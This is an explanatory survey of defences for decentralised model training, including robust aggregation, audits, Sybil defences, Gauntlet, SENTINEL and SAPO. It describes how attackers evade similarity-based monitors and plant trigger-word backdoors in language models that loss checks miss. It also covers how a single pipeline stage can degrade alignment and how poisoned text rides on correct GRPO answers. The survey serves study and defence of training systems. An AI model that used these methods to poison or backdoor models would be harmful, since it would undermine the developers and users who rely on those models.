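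Poor connections between groups of nodes can reduce accuracy even without attackers. In one test, group A had only the digits 0 to 4 and group B only 5 to 9. Two older rules, the geometric median and the trimmed mean, reached only 50% accuracy because nodes in A discarded the one message from B as an outlier. Clipped gossip did as well as plain gossip. In a test on CIFAR-10, both groups had similar data. With the older rules, averaging the models within a group gave over 80% accuracy, but averaging them across both groups gave under 30% because the groups had settled on different solutions.

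Adding one random link between the groups raised γ from 0.015 to 0.029, which, by the formula, reduces the remaining error by a factor of about 3.4. He and colleagues recommend such links as a simple defence. In better-connected networks with two attackers and nine or ten honest nodes, clipped gossip performed best overall.

*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) objects that setting the clipping threshold τ as the theory prescribes requires knowing which nodes are honest, and the nodes do not know this. A practical rule from He and colleagues sets τ from the distances to a node's closest neighbours. It worked well in their tests but gives a slightly smaller threshold than the theory requires.

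### Random audits

Clipping limits the damage in each round but leaves the attackers in the network. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, added audits that expel them. Their method is for volunteers who train a model on public data. A public random seed determines which examples each node must use, so any node can recompute another's gradient. A round has five steps:

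1. Each node computes its gradient and broadcasts hashes of it, short codes that would change if the gradient did.
2. Each node receives one slice of everyone's gradient, combines the slices by centred clipping, and returns the result.
3. The nodes jointly draw a random number that nobody can predict or control. It selects the validators and the node that each one checks.
4. Each validator recomputes the gradient of the node it is checking, instead of computing its own for the next round. If the hashes differ, it makes an accusation.
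5. All the nodes repeat the disputed calculation, and they ban the accused if it cheated or the accuser if it lied.

An attacker might compute its gradient correctly but combine its slice dishonestly. To detect this, the nodes draw a random direction after the results are fixed. Each node then takes the clipped difference between its gradient and the result, and reports how far it points in that direction. If the result is correct, these numbers add up to zero.

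A Byzantine node can also refuse to send data, which is hard to prove to others. Any node may therefore expel another, but it must leave the network too. A Byzantine minority cannot increase its share of the network this way. If 7 of 16 nodes are Byzantine and one leaves to expel an honest node, the Byzantine share falls from 44% to 43%.

The main experiment had those proportions, with sixteen nodes training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Seven of them behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked together in every step. The honest nodes had usually banned all seven within 150 steps of the attack starting, which is consistent with how often attackers are checked. With one validator per step, an honest node checks any given attacker about once in 27 steps, so an attacker who cheats every time has roughly a 0.3% chance of lasting 150 steps.

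With one validator, the model recovered from every attack except *A Little Is Enough*, which required two validators (an eighth of the network's computing power). Without attackers, the method changed the final accuracy by at most 0.6 points from a baseline of about 93.5%. The researchers also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines with seven attackers. It recovered from the attacks they tried, but they did not try *A Little Is Enough* or Xie and colleagues' reversed gradients, which were hard to run efficiently across real machines.

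Because attackers can cheat only a limited number of times before they are banned, training eventually proceeds at the same rate as without them, which momentum and clipping alone do not achieve. Later work on refereed recomputation also uses repeated calculations to settle disputes. But these audits require public data. A hospital, for example, cannot let strangers recompute gradients from its patients' records. Bans also fail if attackers can return under another name.

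### One owner, many nodes

All the limits on f assume that one participant can't pose as many nodes. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that this can happen when no central authority vouches for identities. If registration is also free, f has no upper limit. In a network with 100 honest nodes, an attacker needs 25 false ones to make up a fifth of the total, the share that defeated every rule in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's CIFAR-10 tests. With 100 false nodes, the attacker controls half the network, and no aggregation rule can help.

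Digital signatures do not solve this problem, because they can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key but not that two keys belong to different people. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that nodes can authenticate each other well enough to rule out Sybil identities, while He and colleagues treat them as a separate problem.

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) showed that an attack may need only two false nodes. Ten honest nodes trained a digit classifier, and each held examples of only one digit. The attacker's nodes held pictures of 1s labelled as 7s. The model labelled 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one such node, and 96.2% with two. Only one honest node had correctly labelled 1s, so the two false nodes outnumbered it.

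### FoolsGold

Fung and colleagues' defence, FoolsGold, gives less weight to nodes whose updates resemble each other. They reasoned that Sybil identities, which share one goal, would send more similar updates than honest nodes with different data. This is nearly the opposite of Krum, which favours a gradient with many close neighbours.

1. The server adds up each node's updates over all rounds so far. Random differences between rounds partly cancel, and a shared goal becomes easier to detect.
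2. For every pair of nodes, it computes the cosine similarity of these totals, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Parameters with more influence on the model's answers count for more.
3. It reduces the similarity score of a node that resembles a more suspicious one, so that an honest node is less likely to suffer for a chance resemblance to a Sybil identity.
4. Each node's weight is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other node. The server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, then pushes high weights towards 1 and low ones towards 0.

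Suppose two Sybil identities have a similarity of 0.95 and every honest node's highest similarity is 0.2. The Sybil identities start with a weight of 0.05 and the honest nodes with a weight of 0.8. After step 4, these weights become 0 and 1.

FoolsGold needs no bound on f, and it blocked an attack by 990 Sybil identities on ten honest nodes. MultiKrum failed when attackers exceeded about a third of the network, even though the server was given their exact number. But FoolsGold does worst against a single attacker, whose updates do not resemble any other node's. Fung and colleagues therefore suggest running it together with MultiKrum.

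Honest nodes with similar data can also send similar updates, and *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) warns that FoolsGold may then penalise them. The same paper notes that the method is hard to scale because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of nodes. FoolsGold does not work with secure aggregation, because the server must see each node's update separately.

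Colluders who know about FoolsGold can make their updates look different from each other. If two colluders both want to send the update a, one can send a + ζ and the other a − ζ, where ζ is a large random vector. The two updates then point in almost opposite directions, but their sum is still 2a. This attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all parameters equally, but failed when it compared only the most influential tenth, because the attackers could not add noise to those parameters without spoiling their own attack. When FoolsGold compared only the top hundredth, honest nodes also began to look alike and accuracy fell.

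A more patient group can compute its own similarity scores before each round, then send poisoned updates only when its nodes' similarity is below some threshold, and noise the rest of the time. In a test on handwritten digits, FoolsGold caught the group when the threshold was above 0.27. With a threshold of 0.01 the attack could get through, but it needed at least ten Sybil identities for each honest node that opposed it, instead of just over one. Requiring more identities protects a network only if each one takes money or effort to create.

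### What an identity can cost

An identity check ties each node to a person, a company or a device. It can stop one owner from registering thousands of nodes, but someone must do the checking. Fung and colleagues also assume that attackers can get past it with fake or stolen accounts. Proof of personhood, which He and colleagues mention, aims to give each human one identity without a central authority, but they note that such decentralised solutions can need complex systems.

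Another option is to weight nodes by something scarce instead of counting them. Under proof of stake, a node's influence depends on how much money it has committed. An owner with a fixed sum gains nothing by dividing it among 100 nodes, but a rich attacker can buy influence. A public register alone does not remove the advantage of running many nodes. *Spectral Sentinel* (Mishra, 2025) records nodes and hashes of their updates on a blockchain, but still has to assume that fewer than half of the nodes are Byzantine. The blockchain shows which address sent an update, but not whether one person owns several addresses.

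Computing work is another scarce resource that can limit false identities. Gorbunov and colleagues propose requiring a newcomer to prove that it has computed gradients honestly for many consecutive rounds before its contributions count. An owner with one graphics card cannot do this for 100 nodes at once, so influence is proportional to computing power. The rule also makes bans harder to evade, because an expelled attacker has to repeat the trial period under a new name. It does not stop an attacker with as much hardware as the honest volunteers, or one who works honestly through the trial and then cheats.

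Paying for work done applies the same principle to rewards. One machine posing as ten nodes can earn ten times as much by submitting copies if the network pays each node a fixed amount, but it earns no more than it would as one node if the network pays for each unit of useful work. Gauntlet, used in later open training runs, pays nodes according to how much their contributions improve the model.

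### How many attackers to expect

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and two researchers from Google argued that real systems rarely face as many attackers as the pair's earlier tests had assumed. They pointed out that Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them, as some published attacks assume, would mean controlling 250 million devices. At the paper's price of about $25 for a cheap phone, that many would cost over $6 billion.

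They consider it realistic for attackers to poison the data on at most 0.1% of devices. They set a lower limit of 0.01% for attackers who send arbitrary updates, because this requires breaking into the device's software. These figures come from earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised devices.

The table shows the accuracy of plain averaging at those limits, in percent. FEMNIST is a set of handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shoppers' records.

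| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of nodes poison their data | 0.01% of nodes send false updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe plain averaging as highly robust in these conditions, but losses of nine or ten points are hard to reconcile with that description. The paper is also inconsistent about FEMNIST, because elsewhere it reports that false updates cause a loss of only about 2 points.

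Plain averaging withstands attacks mainly because the server rarely selects a compromised node, but large rounds remove much of this protection. If 0.01% of nodes are compromised and the server draws 50 per round, about one round in 200 includes a compromised node. With 5,000 per round, which the paper gives as the upper end for production systems, about 39% of rounds would.

The case for simple defences is stronger. Norm bounding shortens any update above a set length and then averages the updates, so it takes little more computation than averaging alone. With 1% of nodes compromised, it lost less than one point of accuracy in most tests, as did MultiKrum and the trimmed mean. With 10% compromised, it did about as well as the trimmed mean or better. When nobody attacked, it lost no accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas Bulyan lost over 5 points and Krum almost 40.

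These tests covered only attacks that lower overall accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor reached 50% accuracy with 8 attackers among 80,000 participants, the same 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. The attack targeted plain averaging and relied on enlarged updates, which norm bounding would shrink, but it shows that even a tiny share of attackers can do harm.

The argument also assumes protection against Sybil identities. Shejwalkar and colleagues write that a company whose attackers can run millions of fake accounts should fix its account security before it deploys federated learning. This is reasonable for a large fleet of phones whose maker controls the software and can verify devices. A similar argument applies to hospitals or banks that train together, since they have contracts, professional security staff and a lot to lose.

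It does not carry over to an open network of volunteers, which may have only a few dozen nodes, all contributing to every round. Such a network has no large pool of honest devices to dilute an attack. In a run with 20 nodes, one attacker makes up 5% of the network, 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume for false updates. If joining is free, the same attacker can register another 20 nodes and hold a majority.

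## 2025–2026: open training runs that exchange gradients over the internet

In 2025 and 2026, several projects paid anyone with suitable hardware who joined to help train large language models over the internet. The largest run relied mainly on a validator, a trusted node that scores each contribution by its effect on the model. It did not use Krum, a median or any of their successors.

### Testing a gradient on trusted data

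A robust averaging rule only compares gradients with one another. A server with data of its own can also try a gradient out. Zeno, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta published in 2018, gives each gradient V the score

L(x) − L(x − γV) − ρ‖V‖²

where L is the loss on a small sample of the server's data, γ is the length of the step, and ρ sets a penalty for very long gradients. The server averages the gradients with the highest scores. In FLTrust (2020), Cao, Fang and colleagues used trusted data differently. Their server computes its own update on a small clean dataset and ignores any node whose update points more than 90 degrees away from it. It rescales the remaining updates to the length of its own and gives more weight to those that point in a similar direction.

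Neither method needs an honest majority, but both need trusted data that resembles the nodes' data, which a server coordinating hospitals may not have. This is easier for language models, because they train largely on public text and a validator can draw a new sample whenever it needs one.

### How Gauntlet works

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, applied the same principle in a system called Gauntlet. They ran it on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token, TAO. Each round has six steps:

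1. Every node trains on text that includes a portion assigned only to it, and uploads a compressed pseudo-gradient within a short time window.
2. The validator runs cheap checks on many nodes. It looks for late, missing or badly formatted uploads, and compares two values from each block of parameters with its own copy of the model to see whether the node has fallen behind.
3. It picks a few nodes at random, five in the live run, and measures the loss on random text before and after applying each one's pseudo-gradient by itself.
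4. It ranks these nodes by the improvement and updates a long-term rating for each.
5. It repeats the measurement on each node's assigned text, and checks whether the improvement there is larger than on the random text.
6. It combines the results into one score per node. The 15 nodes with the highest scores enter the average with equal weight.

If a pseudo-gradient lowers the loss from 3.000 to 2.998, its loss score is 0.002. The validator tests it with a smaller step than the real update uses, because one node's contribution is noisier than the average of 15. The scores still vary so much that a node using the same strategy can score well in one round and poorly in the next. The nodes' ranking within a round is more stable, so Gauntlet passes only the ranking to OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

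Step 5 is there to catch copying. Nodes can see each other's uploads, so a lazy node could submit someone else's pseudo-gradient, and an owner could register several nodes and send the same one from each. A copied pseudo-gradient does improve the model, but it should improve the copier's assigned text no more than any other text. The validator records +1 when the assigned text improves more and −1 when it improves less, and keeps a running average μ:

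μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × (+1 or −1)

Here γ sets the length of the memory. A node that does better on its assigned text in 80% of evaluations ends up with a μ of about 0.6. A copier does better only about half the time, so its μ stays near zero. The final score is μ multiplied by the OpenSkill rating, so a copier scores almost nothing however good the original was. Each failed check in step 2 also multiplies μ by 0.75, so four failures in a row remove more than two-thirds of it.

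Payment grows with the square of a node's lead over the lowest score, so an owner who splits one strong node into two, each with half the lead, earns half as much in total. This discourages people who want money from creating Sybil identities, but not an owner who is willing to lose money to get several nodes into the average.

Lidin and colleagues wanted to reward nodes for processing extra data or tuning their settings, which an exact check of each node's work would have ruled out. Participants seem to have responded to these rewards. The live run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. For the first half of the run, its loss fell faster than that of a conventional run with 15 nodes and a fixed amount of data per round, but by the end the two were about level. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The open run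 may have needed more data to reach that score, an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) against 120 billion for the conventional run.

### What the score cannot detect

Lidin and colleagues name two remaining risks: malicious behaviour that the scores do not detect, and a single very large pseudo-gradient that does damage before the node's score falls. They address the second by rescaling every contribution to the same length before averaging. The update then uses only the sign of each entry in the average, so each parameter moves up or down by the same small amount. They chose these simple measures because they found that many of the more sophisticated Byzantine defences add too much computation or slow the training.

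Malicious nodes that escape detection are harder to deal with. The validator measures the loss of five nodes per round while 15 contribute, so it tests a given contributor in at most a third of rounds on average. A node with a good rating could send something harmful in the other rounds. Colluding nodes could also exploit the signs, because where the honest contributions to a parameter nearly cancel, a few small coordinated values determine which way it moves, much as in *A Little Is Enough*.

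A node can insert a backdoor without lowering its score. Its pseudo-gradient can improve the model on ordinary text while also teaching it a response to a secret trigger. This will pass the loss test because the validator's random text is very unlikely to contain the trigger. The attacker can also pass the copying test by doing the assigned training.

The simulations of Gauntlet compared an ordinary node with one that used twice as much data and one that was three steps behind. The ratings distinguished all three, but none of the nodes was malicious. Lidin and colleagues write that rescaling greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine nodes, but they give no figures.

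### Covenant-72B

The same system later ran at 60 times the scale. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by nodes that could join without permission. The run began in September 2025, according to *Checkpoint One*, a progress report by the Templar Research team.

Nodes could join without approval, but each was supposed to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The expense of this hardware limits Sybil identities better than any registration rule. Each node trained its own copy of the model for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then exchanged pseudo-gradients for about 70 seconds. To keep the exchange short, it sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 entries, rounded to two bits each, and carried the rest over to later rounds. Compression like this works poorly with some robust aggregation rules, because if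 most nodes send nothing for a parameter, its coordinate-wise median is zero.

The validator instead scaled contributions relative to their median length. If typical contributions have a length of 1 and one node sends a vector of length 50, that vector is scaled down to a length of about 1. With 17 contributions of equal length, a lone attacker can move the average by at most 2/17, or 12%, of that length. Five colluders could move it by up to 59% if they all scored well enough to be included.

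An average of 24.4 nodes submitted pseudo-gradients in each round. The validator used at most 20 submissions per round, and 16.9 on average. At least 70 different nodes contributed over the run. Participation was lower than planned, so the team had to extend the training schedule to reach its data target. The unused submissions, about 31% of the total, included poor work, failed checks and suspected copies. The paper does not break them down by cause, so the number of attackers can't be determined from these figures.

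The table compares the finished model with the models from two earlier internet runs that admitted only approved participants, and with two models trained in datacentres. The scores are percentages. MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, ARC-Challenge has school science questions, and WinoGrande has sentences with an ambiguous pronoun.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
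|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where trained | Internet, approved nodes | Internet, approved nodes | Internet, open to anyone | Datacentre | Datacentre |
| Parameters (billions) | 10 | 40 | 72 | 65 | 70 |
| Tokens (trillions) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
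| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as the datacentre models, though the training data and methods differ too much for a close comparison. Those models were also old by then, as LLaMA-2 came out in 2023. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, wrote that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

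The two live runs show that strangers can train a large and useful model together, but it is much less clear how well the defences work. Neither run included a controlled attack, in which researchers add known malicious nodes to the network and measure how many get past the validator and what they do to the model. Without this test, a good result may mean that Gauntlet stopped the attackers or that nobody seriously attacked.

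### Who controls the validator

Gauntlet brings back the trusted server that the decentralised methods of 2020–2022 were designed to remove. Several validators on Bittensor, each with tokens at risk as a stake, score the nodes, and a consensus procedure combines their scores to set the payments. But in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the largest stake supplied both the list of 15 nodes whose pseudo-gradients entered the model and the copies of the model that new nodes downloaded. Whoever controls that validator can choose the contributors without running any Byzantine nodes. Lidin and colleagues describe this as a simplification that later versions could remove.

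A month after the Covenant-72B paper, a dispute broke out over who controlled the network. Covenant AI, the company that ran the training, left Bittensor on 9 April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused the Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of effectively controlling the three-person group that approves network upgrades, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare also said that Steeves had cut off payments to Covenant's parts of the network and sold tokens to pressure the company. TAO lost 15% of its value within two hours. Both men had co-written the Gauntlet paper.

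Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend payments and had only sold some of his own tokens, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said the sale affected payments in the same way as any other holder's would. He did not answer the claim about upgrades. In The Block's coverage, neither side alleged that anyone had tampered with the model. But even by Steeves's account, a large token holder can reduce what a project's nodes earn, which makes a network that depends on paid nodes vulnerable.

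Dare said that Covenant's work would continue elsewhere. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*, Steeves rebuilt Subnet 3, the part of Bittensor that had hosted the run, within four days under the name Teutonic and announced a goal of one trillion parameters. Its first model has 8.6 billion. The model's documentation, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, describes a competition that ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026. Participants downloaded the current best model, improved it by any method, and submitted the whole model. The evaluator compared the two models on the same text, and the challenger replaced the current best only if its loss was lower by a set margin with high statistical confidence. Of 2,163 challengers, 203 succeeded.

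The best of them averaged 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B, which has about eight times as many parameters. However, participants chose their own training data, and the documentation does not record whether anyone checked it for benchmark questions.

Teutonic does not average gradients, so it has no aggregation rule to attack, but it also has no way to dilute a malicious contribution. A Covenant-72B node supplied about one-seventeenth of an update, while a winning challenger in Teutonic replaces every parameter. If a challenger with a hidden backdoor wins by achieving a lower loss, everyone else starts the next round from the backdoored model.

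### When each node holds only some of the layers

Gauntlet requires every node to hold the whole model, which is why Covenant-72B needed expensive machines. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) presents another Bittensor network, which divides the model's layers among nodes and pays each node for its work. An earlier competition on the same subnet had rewarded only the winner, which encouraged participants to hoard their models.

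When nodes each hold only some of the layers, they cannot use robust averaging on the activations, because each node computes them from a different text. Nodes that hold the same group of layers (a stage) still average their parameter gradients, and could use Krum or Bulyan for that.

Even then, an honest node that receives corrupted activations computes a wrong gradient from them. Suppose a model has 16 stages and a quarter of the nodes in each of the 14 middle stages are malicious. If each text takes a random path through the stages, the chance that it passes through only honest nodes is 0.75¹⁴, or about 2%, so nearly all the honest nodes' gradients may be wrong.

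Running every calculation twice would expose the false activations, but at the price of half the network's computing power. The trusted verifiers in SENTINEL, the method of Dolatabadi and colleagues, avoid this cost. A verifier does not know the right activations for a given text. It checks only whether they look typical:

1. It keeps a running average of the signals that the stage has sent, one for activations and one for gradients.
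2. It compares each new signal with that average using four measures of distance, including the share of entries whose sign has flipped.
3. It flags a node if any distance is far outside the recent range, and adjusts the limits to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.
4. It bans a node after five violations, or at once if a distance is 100 times the limit. A hundred clean steps cancel one violation.

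When a verifier flags a node, it also notifies the verifiers further along, so that they do not flag honest nodes for passing on the resulting errors.

In the main tests, 128 nodes trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A quarter of the nodes at each stage were malicious, and a quarter of the malicious nodes attacked at any one time. Without attacks, the final loss was 3.82.

| Attack | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL | Malicious nodes caught (%) |
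|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced with zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100 |
| Activations replaced with noise inside the normal range | 7.68 | 3.83 | 100 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100 |
| Gradients replaced with noise inside the normal range | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79 |
| Gradients reversed | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0 |
| Random 1% of gradient signs flipped | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0 |

SENTINEL stopped all the attacks that would have ruined the model. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks it misses do little harm, and they prove that the remaining error is proportional to the detection limit. But the harm is not trivial, because a rise in loss from 3.82 to 3.99 means that the typical probability the model gives the correct next token falls by about 16%.

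In the largest test, with 4 billion parameters and 176 nodes, SENTINEL caught 69% of the malicious nodes, and the final loss was 0.05 higher than in a run without an attack. In one test on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, false alarms were the bigger problem. Five of every eight nodes it flagged were honest, which is too many for a network that pays for work to expel.

### The honest parts that SENTINEL needs

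The method requires honest verifiers and honest nodes for the first and last layers. All nodes must also behave honestly during a warm-up period (1,000 steps in these tests), while the verifiers learn what is normal. Malicious nodes must be a minority at every stage, not just in the network as a whole.

Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many malicious nodes a network can contain if it assigns nodes to stages at random. With p stages, d nodes per stage and a permitted failure probability of ε, the number is

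dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε))

For 100 nodes at each of 16 stages and ε = 1%, the formula allows 492 malicious nodes out of 1,600. For the eight nodes per stage used in the main tests, it gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Small stages are still a weakness, because five malicious nodes out of 128 form a majority if they are all in the same stage.

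One test relaxed the assumption that malicious nodes do not collude. Three of the eight nodes at each stage were malicious, and a varying share of them attacked together. Detection remained reliable until about 60% of the malicious nodes colluded, or 22% of all nodes at a stage. Beyond that, SENTINEL flagged many more honest nodes, probably because the verifier's reference is an average of what the nodes send, so colluding attackers can shift it towards their own values.

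In these experiments, colluding attackers mostly attacked at the same time and did not jointly design signals to stay just inside the limits. In another test, attackers who knew how the verifier worked tried to drift slowly away from its running average, and SENTINEL caught them all. But this attack was strong enough to double the loss when nothing stopped it, so the result is little evidence that SENTINEL would catch gentler drifts.

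### A backdoor from one stage

All of SENTINEL's tests involved attempts to disrupt training, and Dolatabadi and colleagues leave backdoors to future work. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) reports that a node with a few middle layers can plant a backdoor, even though it sees neither the original text nor the final answer and cannot choose the training data. The experiments concern post-training, the stage at which developers adapt a finished language model to particular tasks. The attacker controlled a single intermediate stage of the pipeline and made the whole model misbehave whenever a prompt contained a trigger word.

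With the trigger word in the prompt, the share of responses that met the paper's standard of alignment fell from 80% to 6%. The attack worked whatever subject or dataset the other nodes were using to train the model. Additional safety training afterwards helped, but the backdoor still worked in 60% of cases.

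## 2025: nodes train on each other's text, and poisoned text spreads

In all the networks described so far, nodes exchange gradients, pseudo-gradients, activations or copies of the model. In 2025, nodes in some networks began to exchange text instead. Each node's language model writes answers to practice questions, the nodes send these answers to one another, and each node trains its own model on what it receives. Most of this work trains the models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

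### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to improve a language model's mathematics. Training on one question, or prompt, has four steps:

1. The model writes several different answers. Each answer, including any reasoning that leads up to it, is called a completion.
2. A reward function scores each completion. In mathematics it can simply give 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
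3. The training program converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the completion was above or below the average of its group.
4. It makes every token of the above-average completions more likely, and every token of the below-average ones less likely.

For completion i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

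If two of eight completions are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right completion has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

An earlier method, PPO, has to train a second model, about as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. Leaving out some refinements, the update to the model is

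(1/G) × Σᵢ Aᵢ × (average over the tokens of completion i of ∇ log π(token))

where G is the number of completions in the group, π(token) is the probability that the model gives to a token after the text before it, and ∇ log π(token) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that token more likely. The same number, Aᵢ, multiplies every token in the completion. GRPO has no means of rewarding a good line of reasoning and penalising a bad sentence next to it, unless the reward function scores them separately.

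### Why text is cheap to exchange

The gradient of a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up about 3 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. A typical GRPO batch for such a model might have 32 prompts with 12 completions each. Even if every completion had 1,024 tokens, at about four bytes per token, the batch would take up 1.6 megabytes, nearly 2,000 times less than the gradient. Nodes can compress gradients, as they did in the Covenant-72B run, but text is small enough to send uncompressed.

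Sharing completions also divides the work of writing and checking them, which often takes more computation than the rest of this kind of training, according to *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Any language model can read text, whereas a gradient is useful only to a model with the same parameters. Nodes can therefore form a mixed-model network, in which a laptop with a small model trains alongside a server with a large one. Other projects, such as INTELLECT-2, keep all nodes' weights identical.

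### SAPO

Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised training, presented a method for mixed-model networks in September 2025. It is called Swarm sAmpling Policy Optimization, or SAPO. Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, describe what each node does in a round:

1. It picks some questions from its own collection and writes several completions for each.
2. It sends questions, their correct answers and its completions to the other nodes as plain text.
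3. It builds a training set from some of its own groups of completions and some that it received.
4. It computes the rewards itself and updates its own model, with GRPO or a similar method.

SAPO doesn't combine the nodes' models or updates, so it has no aggregation rule. Each node treats the completions it receives as if its own model had written them, no matter how unlikely its model would be to do so.

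Amico and colleagues tested SAPO on eight copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5. The models trained for 2,000 rounds on nine kinds of puzzle, including logic, fractions and calendar arithmetic, which a program generated and marked. In each round, a node trained on eight questions with eight completions each, and the researchers varied how many of those questions came from other nodes.

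| Questions from the node itself | Questions from other nodes | Total reward over the run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 |
| 6 | 2 | 854 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 |
| 2 | 6 | 946 |

Taking half the questions from outside nearly doubled the total reward, even though each node wrote only half as many completions. Some of the gain may have come from selection rather than from sharing itself. Before choosing from the shared pool, nodes discarded groups whose advantages were all zero, while a node training alone had to use everything it wrote. This filtering could matter a lot. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates that on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 mathematics problems, 44% of groups of eight completions provide no training signal because all eight are right or all eight are wrong.

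With six questions from outside, the models repeatedly learned and then forgot, and their rewards rose and fell. Amico and colleagues suggest that stronger models learned bad behaviour from weaker ones, and that the quality of the shared pool fell because each node contributed only two questions per round.

They also noticed that useful behaviour spread quickly. In early experiments they rewarded the models for using the answer format that the marking program expected, but they soon dropped this reward because the format spread through the network almost at once without it. A completion in the right format was more likely to be marked correct, and other nodes copied the format along with the answer. The attacks described below spread unwanted text in the same way.

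Gensyn also ran an open demonstration in which thousands of volunteers trained various models on their own hardware. After each round, a central program gave each node a puzzle and marked its answer. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters did significantly better in the network than alone after about 175 rounds. Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters, which were stronger to begin with, did about equally well either way. Nodes picked completions at random without discarding uninformative ones, which may have reduced the benefit. By May 2026, Gensyn was not running any official networks of this kind, according to its *RL Swarm* page.

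### When the models differ

The eight models in the controlled SAPO experiment started out identical, so their completions were similar in style and quality. Later studies found that sharing between dissimilar models can do harm even when every node is honest. Zhang and colleagues trained pairs of models on mathematics, first by pooling their completions and then with corrections. The corrections adjust each model's baseline for its ability, give more weight to completions from the stronger model, and give less to text that the learning model would be unlikely to write. The table shows the average percentage score of the weaker model in each pair on seven mathematics tests.

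| Model | Trained with | Before training | Trained alone | Simple pooling | Corrected pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.5 | 68.4 | 58.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.8 | 46.7 | 42.5 | 49.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | 28.9 | 35.1 | 29.4 | 39.0 |

With simple pooling, all three models did worse than when they trained alone, and Qwen3-4B did worse than with no training at all. Their stronger partners also did worse with simple pooling but gained from corrected pooling.

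Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, also found that pooling everything lowered average accuracy in a pair of unlike models. In their best method, a node received a correct completion from its partner only when all of its own completions for that question were wrong.

This rule is sensible among honest nodes, but an attacker could exploit it. A malicious node that always answers correctly could insert its text exactly where the learning model has no correct completion of its own. Neither study included malicious nodes.

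### How a correct answer carries unwanted text

Two months after SAPO, Blagoev and Ersoy of Gensyn, with Chen, showed in *Hail to the Thief* (2025) how easily a malicious node could exploit such a network. The attacker needs to know the correct answer to a question and how the reward function works. The attacker then writes a completion with the right answer in the right format, and adds whatever the other models are meant to learn.

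In their main example, the attacker puts the phrase "All hail to the thief" at the start of the reasoning in an otherwise correct solution to a word problem. The reward function checks only for the correct answer in the place reserved for it, so the completion gets the full reward of 1. If most other completions in the group are wrong, this one has a high advantage, and GRPO makes the model more likely to produce the phrase along with the mathematics.

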